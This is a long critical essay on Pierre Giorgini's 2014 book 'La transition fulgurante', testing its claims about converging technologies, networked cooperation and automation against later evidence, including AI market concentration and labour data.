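# Pierre Giorgini's "La transition fulgurante" (2014): its argument, its reception and its later revision

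## The 2014 book and its claim that technologies reinforce one another

*La transition fulgurante* is an essay by the French engineer Pierre Giorgini, published by the Catholic publisher Bayard in 2014. Giorgini uses "transition fulgurante", roughly "lightning-fast transition", to describe the present upheaval, in which he believes new technologies, new ways of cooperating and a new economy are driving one another forward. The subtitle is *Vers un bouleversement systémique du monde ?* ("Towards a systemic upheaval of the world?"). Université Catholique de Lille's *Pierre Giorgini distingué pour La Tentation d'Eugénie* (2018), a press release from his own university, includes the question mark, but Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France's *Pierre Giorgini's conference*, a lecture announcement, omits it, which makes the subtitle read like a forecast.

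Giorgini came to the subject from telecoms management. He taught at a national telecommunications institute and founded ENIC, an engineering school in Lille, then held several posts at France Télécom, the former state telephone company now called Orange. He was director of human resources, according to IÉSEG's *New Rector at the Université Catholique de Lille*, and head of skills development for the whole group, according to HEC Montréal's *President-Rector, Université Catholique de Lille*. He later became deputy chief executive of Orange's innovation and research arm, the post that the author's note to his book *The Contributory Revolution* lists first. After running ISEN, a Lille engineering school for electronics and digital technology, he took over the Catholic University of Lille in June 2012. The book came out two years later, and Université Catholique de Lille traces it to his human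 resources work at Orange and his first "confrontations" with the university's philosophers, theologians and ethicists.

Giorgini presented the argument in person in November 2014, when the Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic forum on social questions dating from 1904, met at his university. Giorgini and Guillebaud's *La transition fulgurante* (2014) is the text of that session, in which Giorgini sets out the book's thesis and Jean-Claude Guillebaud, a journalist and essayist, replies. A story from the talk probably helps explain the book's origin. As head of human resources, Giorgini used to spend an hour of each job interview on the candidate's university record, and he often forgot to fill in the boxes for human qualities and openness to art. Twenty years later, at Orange, facing strong competition from the operator Free, he and his colleagues had begun to look for people who knew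 something of art or had lived abroad. He wanted to know why his criteria had changed.

Giorgini compared himself to the Facteur Cheval, the country postman who built a palace from stones he gathered on his rounds. The first part of the book is the palace, his own perspective on what he has seen at work. The second part adds counterpoints from other disciplines, and Jérôme Vignon, the president of the Semaines sociales, wrote the preface. Giorgini told his audience that his view was partial and biased, that he wanted people to contest it, and that a second volume was on the way. It would therefore be unfair to judge the book as a research study based on a dataset, but its factual claims still need to be right because its argument consists largely of examples.

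### Three transitions

The thesis has two levels. First, several technologies combine to produce a transition in technoscience, which is science and technology taken as one activity in which research and application drive each other. Second, that transition combines with a social shift in how people cooperate, from hierarchies towards networks of equals, and an economic shift towards production that depends on creativity and joint work. Giorgini calls the whole change "systemic", meaning that all the parts act on one another, so no single part explains the outcome.

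People who summarised Giorgini's argument tended to keep only the technology. In the opening speeches in Semaines sociales de France's *L'homme et les technosciences, le défi* (2015), Laurent Ulrich, the archbishop of Lille, described the transition as born of the combination of biology, information and knowledge technologies. An American report of 2002 had already made the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science a standard theme, and Guillebaud noted that Giorgini discusses it in the book. Giorgini adds the loop that runs out through society and back. He kept this part in his later summary in *La révolution contributive* (ISTE, 2021), which described the earlier argument as the combination of a powerful technoscientific transition with the mass emergence of networked cooperation. That summary no longer treats the economy as a separate element.

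### The mechanism, step by step

At the centre Giorgini puts what he calls digital hyper-power, and his image for it is the core of a reactor. Its growth, he stressed, has been exponential. A quantity that grows linearly adds the same amount every year, while one that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor, which makes it easy to underestimate for a long time. He gave three measures:

- For processing, hardware that performs a trillion operations per second now fits on a quarter of a piece of confetti.
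- For storage, a holographic disc of 4 terabytes, or 4 trillion characters, would soon be in children's schoolbags, and a multilayer version would hold ten times as much, the equivalent of the François Mitterrand library in Paris.
- For transmission, a worldwide television broadcast of 1962 had 27 minutes of airtime, whereas a single transatlantic cable could now carry ten million high-definition channels at once.

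Giorgini is right about the direction of change. Processing has a long record of growth, with chip makers doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades. The other two measures are less exact. Minutes of airtime and numbers of channels are different quantities, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. Holographic discs never went on sale to consumers, but this barely weakens the argument because storage kept growing through flash memory and remote data centres.

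Giorgini sets the other technologies around this core. In the talk he announced seven factors but numbered only the first three and ran the rest together, so this report describes the fields without trying to count them. The first is the augmented human, with glasses that display the internet over the wearer's field of view and artificial arms controlled by the wearer's intentions. The second is humanised machines, meaning robots and software agents that take on the work of factory workers and journalists. His examples of virtual reality included design software that tests an object before it is built, and displays that would let a visitor to the ruined abbey of Cluny see it as it stood before the French Revolution.

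Nanotechnology has a special role because it gives electronics, biology and chemistry a common scale. All three now work with molecules, so a technique from one can serve another. Giorgini's clearest example is the micro-drone, which engineers can build only because they can fit nano-batteries into its wings. Connected objects each carry some computing of their own, and by exchanging data they behave intelligently as a group. Giorgini imagined thousands of driverless vehicles with two, four or six seats replacing public transport. He took a parallel idea about energy from the American essayist Jeremy Rifkin, who expected households to produce and store their own power and share it over a smart grid. The region around Lille had commissioned an energy plan from Rifkin, according to the Semaines sociales de France's programme of visits.

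Three-dimensional design and printing best show how the technologies are meant to reinforce one another. Computing power becomes cheap enough for an engineer to turn an intuition into a 3D model, while software works out how each choice affects the rest of the design. Giorgini had watched this at Thales, the French electronics and defence group, and came away asking why engineering schools still taught students to do such calculations themselves. A printer then makes a small physical version almost at once, which lets several people work on the design together, including some who could never have read the equations. Their joint work calls for more modelling, and so for more computing. Giorgini said that the digital core both stimulates these developments and is stimulated by them. One of the university's engineering schools, within walking distance of his office, had a workshop with 3D printers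 for prototypes next to a room for joint design.

Giorgini used the telephone to illustrate the wider loop, between technology and society. Drawing on a 1980 book by Gérard Métayer, he recalled that families at first opposed the telephone because they feared relatives would stop meeting on Sundays. Then people arranged their lives around it, and now they can hardly manage without it. Technology makes a new form of cooperation possible, the cooperation creates habits, and the habits make the technology indispensable. This mechanism is real and familiar, and Giorgini explains it more clearly than any other link in his argument.

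### Many advances, or one system?

Giorgini said that visiting CEA Tech, a public technology research centre in Grenoble, felt like watching popcorn jump in all directions. The comparison undercuts his claim that technologies reinforce one another, because kernels pop together when they share a hot pan, without setting one another off. Similarly, cheap computing could let glasses, robots, printers and drones all advance at the same time without any of them helping the others, and a tour of laboratories would look the same.

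Most of the examples in the talk fit this simpler account. Computing helps virtual reality and robotics, and nano-batteries help drones, but Giorgini rarely traces an effect in the opposite direction. His scheme, as he presents it, has a centre that supplies a periphery, which resembles the star-shaped organisation he thinks the world is leaving behind. To show that these technologies form a system in his sense, he would need examples of large effects in both directions.

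Feedback between technologies can be real but too weak to matter. If one extra unit of computing power leads to *a* units of joint design, and each of those creates demand for *b* further units of computing, then one trip round the loop adds *ab* units of computing. As long as *ab* is below 1, repeated trips multiply the original increase by 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*). If *ab* is 0.05, the loop adds about 5% to the effect that cheap computing would have had alone. If *ab* is 0.9, it multiplies that effect by ten. Giorgini gives no figures that would help to estimate *ab* for any of his loops, and only a value close to 1 would justify the word "fulgurante".

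3D printing surely adds little to the demand for computing power, because designers with printers buy far less of it than the owners of phones and data centres. The link from computing to cheap printers is also weaker than it looks. Computing helped, but home printers became cheap around 2010 in large part because a key patent on melting and layering plastic expired in 2009, which let hobbyists and small firms copy the process. Giorgini was right that households would be able to afford printers priced under 200 dollars, though most households, unlike engineers and hobbyists, did not take them up.

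Other examples of technologies reinforcing one another are much stronger, and Giorgini did not use the best one. Video-game players paid for the development of graphics processors. Around 2012 researchers showed how well the same chips could train neural networks, the programs behind today's artificial intelligence, and AI companies' spending now pays for each new generation of processors. AI has thus had an enormous effect on the development of graphics processors, though the two technologies had little to do with each other at the start. The weakness of the printing example therefore does not refute Giorgini's general idea, but the idea has to be demonstrated case by case, and a catalogue of advances does not do this.

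Giorgini introduced the transition as a phenomenon "of entropy", which he explained as one where all the elements of the system act on one another. "Feedback" or "interdependence" would have expressed this better, because entropy means something else in physics. In Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, *S* = *k* ln *W*, the entropy *S* of a system depends on the number *W* of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and *k* is a constant. The definition does not involve mutual influence. An ideal gas has a definite entropy even though its particles are assumed to exert no forces on one another at a distance. By 2021, in *La révolution contributive*, Giorgini was using entropy to mean disorganisation and unpredictability, which is much nearer to the usual sense, and treating it as a force that living things have to resist. The 2014 thesis does not depend on the misused word, but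 a reader who takes it literally will wrongly think the argument is based on physics.

Giorgini's error about Calico is more serious, because he used the company as evidence for his argument. He described it as a Google programme aimed at the convergence of humanised machines and mechanised humans, but Google set it up in 2013 to research ageing and age-related diseases. His description, if correct, would have been strong evidence for a link between two of his factors, since one of the richest companies in the world would have been paying to join them. Google was investing in robotics and artificial intelligence at the time, as Giorgini also said, and Calico was welcomed by some transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. But neither fact makes Calico a project to merge people with machines. Without it, the evidence for the convergence is little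 more than the observation that both fields were active.

Giorgini's description of the artificial arm needs a smaller correction. He described the arm as under the direct command of the brain, but then credited its abilities to myoelectric signals, which are electrical signals from muscles. An arm of this kind detects activity in the wearer's remaining muscles, which is impressive but far from a link between brain and machine.

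Giorgini's main example of the connected human was Google Glass. He reported, without naming a survey, that 72% of Americans wanted to ban the glasses because of the small camera in the frame, and that Google was preparing a light to show when the camera was filming. Two months after the talk, Google stopped selling the glasses to the public. Smart glasses, including Meta's, have since found buyers, so the example has held up fairly well as a guess about the direction of the technology. It is a poor example of reinforcement, however, because people's reaction to the device was feedback of the kind that slows a change down. Giorgini saw the resistance but treated it as a setback that an indicator light might fix. His account gives no way to tell in advance whether people who distrust a technology will come to depend on it, as families did with the telephone, or reject it, as the public did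 with Glass, at least for some years.

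## The shift from hierarchies to networks of equals

Giorgini believes that people who grew up in industrial society unconsciously think in a few standard shapes. In the 2014 talk, published as Giorgini and Guillebaud, he named the tree or pyramid, in which orders come down through ranks; the star, in which a centre coordinates a periphery; and the flow, familiar from company quality plans, which runs from a supplier to a customer. He said that these shapes had structured the thinking of the second industrial revolution and that he still found them almost everywhere, in management and even in the organisation of society. He thought the internet was shifting all this towards *le mode coopératif maillé*, or meshed cooperation, in which all members of a network have the same status and both produce and consume.

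Suppose that seven people work together, and Marie needs a pump that Paul has.

- **Tree:** there is a manager, two foremen and four workers. Marie asks her foreman, who asks the manager, who asks the other foreman, who asks Paul. The request takes four steps, and three people can stop it.
- **Star:** Marie asks the dispatcher, who asks Paul. That is two steps, and only the dispatcher can stop it.
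- **Flow:** the seven form a line, with Paul as the supplier at one end and Marie as the customer at the other. Her order passes back through five people, and the pump comes forward the same way. If Paul ever needs something from Marie, there is no procedure for it.
- **Mesh:** Marie asks Paul. Next week he may ask her.

The tree, the star and the line each need six connections for seven people. A mesh in which everyone can reach everyone needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections for *n* people, or 21 for seven people and about 144 million for 17,000. Cheap computing makes this possible, which is why Giorgini ties the social change to the digital one. But nobody can read messages from 16,999 other people. A large mesh needs some way of sorting messages, and whoever sorts them has a position that the other members lack.

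Giorgini uses the term co-elaboration for the way people in a mesh jointly work out a product, a lesson or a decision without a central designer. He thought it would affect every sector. Managers were talking about turning their staff into "co-elaborators", and supermarket chains were wondering what to do with their thousands of hectares.

### The cases

The example closest to co-elaboration of a product was the Fiat Mio, a concept car shown at the São Paulo motor show in 2010 and, according to Giorgini, designed by 17,000 "co-creators" in Brazil. Autocar's *Fiat Mio concept revealed* gives that figure as the number of people registered as official collaborators, and registering on a website involves much less than designing a car. But Aegis Media's *Case study 01*, from the advertising group whose agency built the website, reports that around 17,000 people from 160 countries sent suggestions.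 Giorgini's number is therefore about right as a count of participants, though they were not all in Brazil.

Fiat's own designers processed the ideas, made the final decisions and, in Aegis Media's phrase, "acted as guardians of the concept". Fiat's side set the questions, grouped the answers into 21 topics, and drew alternative styles for the public to vote on. Participants could comment on one another's ideas, and the company explained its decisions online, so they had more say than car buyers usually get. The project was still a star network, with Fiat at the centre and a very large number of participants around it. Its stated purpose was to engage consumers with the brand, and Fiat never put the Mio on sale.

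In crowdfunding, many people each put a small sum into a project. Giorgini said that they sometimes do this without any intermediary, much as villagers organise a game of boules on the square. He calls this disintermediation, the removal of go-betweens such as banks, publishers or shops from an exchange. Most crowdfunding, however, goes through a platform such as Kickstarter or the French site Ulule, which chooses the projects it lists and takes a commission. The change matters to a film-maker whom no bank would fund, but it replaces one central intermediary with another.

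Giorgini put local currencies and bitcoin side by side in the talk, although they work quite differently. An association usually issues a French local currency, such as the sol he mentioned, against a reserve of euros. Its members may run it democratically, but it is still a centre. Bitcoin has no issuer. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger and check payments by the same rules, which makes it the purest mesh among his cases. Yet miners, who own the computers that add entries to the ledger, join pools to even out their winnings. In June 2014, five months before the talk, one pool, GHash.IO, briefly passed half of the network's mining power, enough in principle to block other people's payments. Some miners then left, and its share fell.

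Giorgini's self-coordinating driverless vehicles are only weakly comparable to human cooperation, because vehicles have no interests of their own. Whoever writes the software decides which car gives way and which passenger a car collects first. Companies such as Waymo dispatch their robotaxis centrally, even though each car drives itself.

Decentralisation has gone furthest in energy. Millions of homes now have solar panels, much as Rifkin expected, but those that store power mostly use lithium batteries rather than the hydrogen he predicted. In his preface to *La révolution contributive* (ISTE), Rifkin credits Giorgini with equipping the Lille university with solar power and a digital system that lets it disconnect from the public grid when necessary. He describes the energy as having zero marginal cost, meaning that once the panels are paid for, each additional unit costs nothing.

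A campus like this depends less on its electricity supplier, but households that share power over a public grid still need an operator to keep supply and demand equal from second to second. The equipment also comes from a very concentrated industry. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) puts China's share of the world's silicon metal, the raw material of solar cells, at 87%, and its share of the processing of graphite, which goes into batteries, at 93%.

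### Communities, the state and daily choices

Giorgini drew a loose political programme from these cases. He argued that modern societies developed by delegation, as citizens gave the state and markets the means to produce goods and services for them. As a young engineer he had felt that he was helping to create value for everyone. He suspected that this feeling was fading, but left it to sociologists to check. He thought households were now taking back the initiative, and he put particular hope in "communities of economic resilience", whose members find among themselves the means to live well despite a crisis. The state would keep its essential sovereign functions, but it should support what emerges from such groups instead of "descending" on citizens.

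A member of the audience asked whether sharing would wipe out the revenue from VAT, the sales tax that helps pay for redistribution. Giorgini replied that economists, the World Bank and Europe increasingly saw these communities as shock absorbers, and that a new balance might form between them and taxation. This was a reasonable hope, but he didn't answer the question about revenue.

Sharing goods may reduce tax revenue less than the questioner feared. Suppose ten neighbours each plan to buy a drill for 120 euros, including 20 euros of VAT. If they share one drill instead, the state collects 20 euros rather than 200. But the neighbours still have 1,080 euros, and if they spend it on other goods taxed at the same rate, they pay another 180 euros in VAT, which brings the total back to 200. The state does lose revenue when people work for one another unpaid instead of earning and spending money,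 which is closer to what Giorgini had in mind. He did not estimate the size of this loss. Mutual aid also can't move money from rich places to poor ones, as taxation does, because a community can share only what its members have.

Giorgini illustrated individual responsibility with a story about a young man who asked him what could be done about Google and thought that Europe and the government should act. Giorgini asked which search engine he used, and the young man said Google. Giorgini wanted people to keep voting but also to see that their daily acts have a universal side. He also rejected the idea that people must be perfectly consistent before they can act, which would exclude anyone who still owns a car.

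That last point is sensible. The Google story is weaker evidence than he thought, because the young man's choice was not entirely his own. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, in part by paying phone makers and browser developers to make it the default. A court can end those contracts, which one user cannot do by switching.

### Equal status and unequal power

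Giorgini had reservations about meshed cooperation. He said that intermediaries regulate exchanges and set norms that protect the most fragile, so removing them has drawbacks. New French rules reflected the same view by requiring crowdfunding platforms, from October 2014, to register and warn lenders of the risks. Giorgini also warned of what the essayist Jacques Attali calls "hyperdemocracy", a democracy of opinion in which people online can behave like a herd, and referred his audience to the sociologist Dominique Cardon on this. At the end of the session, he called the mesh an opportunity that becomes a risk when it is "in the hands of big data".

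The remark about big data deserved more than a clause, because it threatens the whole idea. If somebody can control the network, its members are not equals in the sense Giorgini cares about. Members have equal status when the rules let them send and receive the same things, but their power depends more on what the others lose if they withdraw. If three of Marie's colleagues have pumps, she loses only a minute if Paul refuses to help. If only Paul has one, he can set the terms, even though the network's rules are the same for both of them.

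Networks can also produce this inequality without anyone breaking the rules. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert modelled a network in which each newcomer tends to connect to members who already have many connections. The chance of choosing member *i* is *k*ᵢ/Σ*k*ⱼ, where *k*ᵢ is the number of connections *i* has and the sum runs over all members. Someone with 50 connections is then ten times as likely to receive the next one as someone with 5, and a few members become hubs. Equal status therefore does not guarantee equal power. It is more likely to lead to equal power where members can leave easily, as the miners in GHash.IO could.

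### Concentration among AI providers

By 2021 Giorgini accepted that the dream of technology breaking up mass society had not come true, though he still saw early signs of it. The AI industry now shows how far decentralisation has got, with many more organisations taking part but a handful controlling what the rest need.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used news articles, press releases and company blogs to chart which companies supply, fund or work with each other. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% held 80% of the ties, and Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most. The method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because the researchers began by searching for 36 model providers by name, which was bound to turn up ties to those firms. However, they counted all ties equally, regardless of the money involved, and they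 expect revenue to be even more concentrated.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen even as the number of companies has grown. Two of their measures, the share of the top 10% and the Gini coefficient of inequality, did rise after an initial dip. But they report that a third measure, the number of equal-sized actors that would give the same concentration, also rose, which suggests less concentration. All three can rise together if, for example, an industry goes from 5 hubs among 50 firms to 8 among 500, which gives it more hubs but also makes it more unequal. This seems the most likely explanation here, and it does not describe a network of equals.

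Akimitsu measured market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Layer of the industry | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
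| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, and it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Still, the order of the layers is convincing, and it fits the point about withdrawal. A developer who falls out with one model provider can try a dozen others, but no other company sells the machines that chipmakers buy from ASML.

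*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop behind some of this concentration, in which access to computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Giorgini looked for this kind of reinforcement among technologies in 2014, but this loop favours whoever is already ahead.

The best evidence for his argument comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked their use on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated, but the share held by developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. This is a real transfer of power, because nobody can take back a model once a user has downloaded it. But users still need chips to run it, and they mostly find their models through one company's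 website.

Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the market's structure is not settled, and sketches four futures that depend on how much capital a newcomer needs and whether models become interchangeable. In one, many firms can make capable models, just as many can make a medicine once its patent has expired. In another, each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up. Meshed cooperation would have its best chance where newcomers need little capital, though even there they would all depend on ASML's machines until another company learns to build them.

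## Automation, work and education: the forecasts of 2014 and what followed

Giorgini's idea of an economic transition starts from a short history of what makes people valuable at work. In Giorgini and Guillebaud, he said that for three million years it was strength and manual skill, without which nobody could feed a family. About 10,000 years ago people began to multiply their strength by domesticating animals, and steam, the combustion engine and electricity later multiplied it far more. Then robots took over manual skill, and human value moved to ingenuity and intelligence, by which he mostly meant the ability to calculate and analyse. Giorgini thought computers were about to take over this work too, and that value was therefore moving towards creativity and the ability to communicate with people unlike oneself.

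The history makes sense if pay follows scarcity. Once a machine does a task cheaply, nobody can earn much by doing it, and employers pay for whatever the machine still can't do. But this doesn't guarantee that there will always be tasks machines can't do. Horses worked on farms for thousands of years, and when tractors became cheaper, farmers replaced them instead of giving them other work. Finding new work after each earlier change is therefore weak evidence that people will find it after the next. People have far more abilities than horses, though, so the comparison doesn't show that they will suffer the same fate.

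### A shock to services

Giorgini expected an unprecedented productivity shock in services. In his account, white-collar workers had replaced blue-collar workers, and most of them processed information, work that software would soon do. He expected software to write newspaper articles, perhaps novels, and even sitcom scripts, which he believed machines were already writing in the United States.

As a precedent, he cited the decline of manual workers from 70% of employees at the end of the Second World War to 20% in 2014. The first figure is too high for France. At the 1954 census, manual workers made up about a third of the workforce and employees about two thirds, so roughly half of employees were manual workers, or 60% if one counts farm labourers. By 2014 Insee, the national statistics office, put manual workers at about a fifth of people in work, which is slightly more than a fifth of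 employees. The fall was smaller than he said, and it averaged about half a percentage point a year over 60 years. Much of it could happen through retirement and children choosing other work, though this was little comfort in the mining and textile towns around Lille. Imports also removed some of these jobs, so machines don't explain the whole decline.

Higher productivity doesn't determine how many jobs remain either. Suppose software doubles what each employee of an accounting firm can do. If lower prices lead customers to buy 50% more accounting, the firm needs 1.5/2, or 75%, of its old staff. If they buy twice as much, it needs all of them. Giorgini gave reasons to expect output per worker to rise, but he didn't discuss how much more people would buy.

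### Phelps and the creative economy

Giorgini described the new stage as a move from an economy centred on productive efficiency to one centred on creative intensity, an idea he credited to Edmund Phelps, the 2006 Nobel laureate in economics. Phelps does put creativity at the centre of economic life, but he thinks the West once had a creative economy and largely lost it. In *Mass Flourishing* (2013), he argued that countries prosper through "dynamism", the desire and the space to innovate, among ordinary people in all kinds of jobs. In his account, Britain and Germany lost half or more of this dynamism in the 1940s, France in the early 1960s and the United States in about 1970. He thought innovation had since narrowed largely to the technology industries.

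Phelps had not changed his mind a decade later. In *Mass Flourishing and Economic Dynamism*, Phelps (2024) cited American figures for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Its cumulative growth fell from 0.446 in 1950–70 to 0.243 in 1970–90, then recovered only to 0.302 in 1990–2010.

Giorgini also differed from Phelps in expecting creativity to grow out of cooperation. Phelps traces dynamism to individualism, including competition and the courage to stand apart from one's community, and he lists service to others among the traditional values of less innovative societies. Giorgini could reasonably have cited Phelps on why creative work is satisfying, but not as evidence that a creative economy was arriving.

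His other evidence was an OECD study, which he did not name, that put the creative economy at 27% of Europe's output, with growth of 5 to 7% a year. It used a broad definition that covered companies for which creativity is central to performance. The share depends heavily on the definition used. A 2013 study by the European Patent Office and the EU's trade mark office put industries that rely heavily on copyright at about 4% of EU output, and those that rely heavily on any intellectual property, including trade marks, at 39%.

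The 6% growth rate is harder to believe. A sector that produces 27% of output and grows by 6% a year adds about 1.6 percentage points (0.27 × 6) to the growth of the whole economy. The EU economy grew by less than 2% in 2014 and hardly at all in the two years before. If Giorgini's figures were right and were adjusted for inflation, the other 73% of the economy was stagnant or shrinking.

### The robot worker and the robot newspaper

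Giorgini told his audience that they could rent a Korean robot for $97,000 a year to do about 80% of the tasks of an *ouvrier spécialisé*. Despite the name, this is French industry's term for a semi-skilled worker, who learns a single post on the line fairly quickly. He named neither the robot's maker nor a source.

If the claim was true, the robot was worth renting only in a busy factory. Suppose a semi-skilled worker costs an employer $40,000 a year. On one shift, the robot does at most 80% of that worker's job, which is worth $32,000, or about a third of its rent. If it runs day and night in place of three workers, its work is worth $96,000 and almost covers the rent. Somebody must still do the other 20% of the tasks, and if these come up every few minutes, the factory saves much less.

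Such machines have become cheaper. ROBOTIS's *AI Worker FFW-SG2 [US]*, a sales page, lists a Korean-made semi-humanoid robot for industrial work at a purchase price of $69,000. Elon Musk has set a target price of $20,000 for Tesla's humanoid, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI gets physical* (2025). The same article describes a humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina that could process up to 1,000 tasks a day. Over a ten-hour shift, this is one task every 36 seconds, so each "task" is probably something like picking up a part and putting it in place. A robot that does this reliably is useful, but it has not taken over 80% of a worker's job.

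Robots still lack much of the skill of human hands. Fortune's *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (2026) describes a worker who folds banquet napkins about once a month so that a company called RLWRLD can turn the footage into training data. Hyemin Cho, who handles business strategy there, said that skill at delicate tasks would determine whether humanoids could work in varied industrial settings and in homes. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Factory robots took over repetitive movements, but machines came to do a great deal of office analysis before they could match much of people's manual skill. Giorgini's history gives the opposite order, with machines taking over manual skill before analysis.

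Giorgini also reported that an American news agency expected the first business newspaper written entirely by robots in 2020, offering a more optimistic or more pessimistic view of the US economy on request. The Associated Press did start automating its reports on company earnings in 2014, and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000, but the software only fitted figures into prepared sentences. The closest match came in March 2025, when the Italian daily *Il Foglio* began a month-long experiment with a four-page edition written by AI in response to its journalists' questions, though this wasn't a business paper. Anyone can now get the optimistic or pessimistic analysis, however, from a chatbot in seconds.

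### Hiring, schools and the meaning of a job

Giorgini took Orange's new interest in recruits who knew art or had lived abroad as a sign that employers already felt the shift. His example came from one company, and he didn't say whether these recruits did better work. Free, the competitor that prompted the change, had won many of its customers by selling broadband for 29.99 euros a month, a price that owed as much to efficiency as to imagination.

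His criticism of schools was broader. Thirty or forty years earlier, he said, a future engineer might first have earned a vocational certificate as a fitter, someone who shapes and assembles metal parts by hand. Since then the education system had begun to train and select people for their abilities with numbers, logic and analysis, which he called left-brain abilities. It was choosing students for the tasks that machines were about to take over. He also thought that software able to find and write up information called into question the close links between learning and remembering, and between learning and investigating.

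The left-brain label is poor neuroscience. Some functions, such as language, do depend more on one side, but in a 2013 study of about 1,000 brain scans, University of Utah researchers found no sign that individuals favour one hemisphere overall. The educational argument doesn't depend on the label. Phelps offers it some support, since his co-author Gylfi Zoega found in a statistical analysis that economies tended to perform better where children were taught to be independent and worse where they were taught to be obedient. But countries differ in many other ways, so this can't show that changing the schools would change the economy.

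Learning to calculate is still useful even when a machine can do it perfectly. An engineer who has never worked through the equations may not notice when the software is based on wrong assumptions. Schools can reasonably spend less time on routine calculation, but some people must still be able to check the results.

When a member of the audience asked whether the transition was leading to a world without jobs, Giorgini replied by asking what we call a job. He said society treats people as either in or out and fails to recognise many who create value. He knew people in deep poverty who helped at the Restos du cœur, a charity that gives meals to the poor. This is a fair complaint about status, but recognition alone would leave such volunteers poor, and Giorgini didn't say in his answer who would pay people whose work no employer wants. Phelps was more practical on this point in 2013, when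 he called for large subsidies to employers of low-wage workers.

### Teaching at Lille

As head of the Université Catholique de Lille, Giorgini could act on his ideas about education. The university dates its innovation policy to 2012, the year he took over, when it created a vice-presidency for innovation under the biologist Jean-Charles Cailliez. Its engineering schools hold codesign sessions in more than 2,000 square metres of workshops and shared workspace, where students develop products with companies. In the Humanicité district, around a hospital, residents help to design and test projects that will affect them. A design school followed in July 2017.

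The most radical change is Cailliez's *classe renversée*, or "overturned class", which he describes in *Quand un prof innove en mode design thinking*, an interview with the publisher Dunod. In an ordinary flipped class, students study the teacher's material at home and discuss it in class. In Cailliez's molecular genetics course, they get no material. Teams of six or seven, mixing strong and weak students, find the information, write the chapters and prepare possible exam questions. They then try out their course on the professor, who acts as the only pupil. At the end of each session, the students can propose changes to the method.

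Cailliez admits that the class doesn't cover the whole syllabus. He aims for the two thirds to three quarters that students usually understand from lectures, and says that they absorb it better and remember it for longer. If so, covering less would be worthwhile, but he offers no test results, only his own observations and what students tell him. A fair test would be to teach two similar groups, one by lectures and one by his method, and give both the same exam six months later.

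Wider research makes his claim plausible. In 2014, Scott Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies of science, engineering and mathematics courses and found that students in traditional lectures were about one and a half times as likely to fail as those in courses with active learning. But most of the active-learning courses changed much less than Cailliez's, and their teachers still supplied the content.

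In his preface to *La révolution contributive*, published by ISTE, Rifkin also warmly praised the teaching reforms. He wrote that students increasingly learned in teams and taught one another, that their teachers worked across disciplines, and that the university encouraged volunteering with local organisations. He called the results "extraordinary", but he listed only new ways of teaching and gave no measure of what students learned. He was hardly an outside judge, since he opened the preface by saying what a pleasure it had been to work with Giorgini and the university.

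Giorgini returned to the subject in "Imagining education for transition", a 2015 article for the journal *Projet*. It is his most viewed article on Cairn.info, a portal for French-language research, according to his author page there, *Pierre Giorgini*. AI has since made his question about learning and investigating much more pressing, including for his own university's methods. A team in the overturned class can now ask a chatbot to write its chapter. Explaining the chapter to a professor who keeps asking questions still takes effort, so this may be the most valuable part of the exercise.

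### What machines can do and who has work

AI capabilities support Giorgini's forecast for services much better than they did two years ago. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, including design, animation and architecture. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Few professions have faced a competitor that improved this fast, though a client would still turn down more than half of its work.

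Employment has changed far less. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) summarises a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

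The report names AI only as a possible cause, which is reasonable given the dates. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not have replaced many office workers. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI may well explain more of the gap in later years, but it is impossible to tell how much from the total alone.

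Expectations of automation could reduce hiring before machines can do the work. The economist Robert Shiller called fears about jobs warranted but warned that frenzied fears could be self-fulfilling (Cirrone, 2026, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*). For example, a law firm that expects software to draft contracts next year may not recruit trainees this year. The trainees lose out whether or not the software arrives, and the firm may later lack experienced lawyers.

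### Creative work as a refuge

Giorgini expected people to move towards creative work, but he also expected machines to write novels and scripts. The two forecasts are compatible only if machines do just the routine writing and people do the more original work. Many of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* are creative, which suggests that this division between human and machine work is changing quickly.

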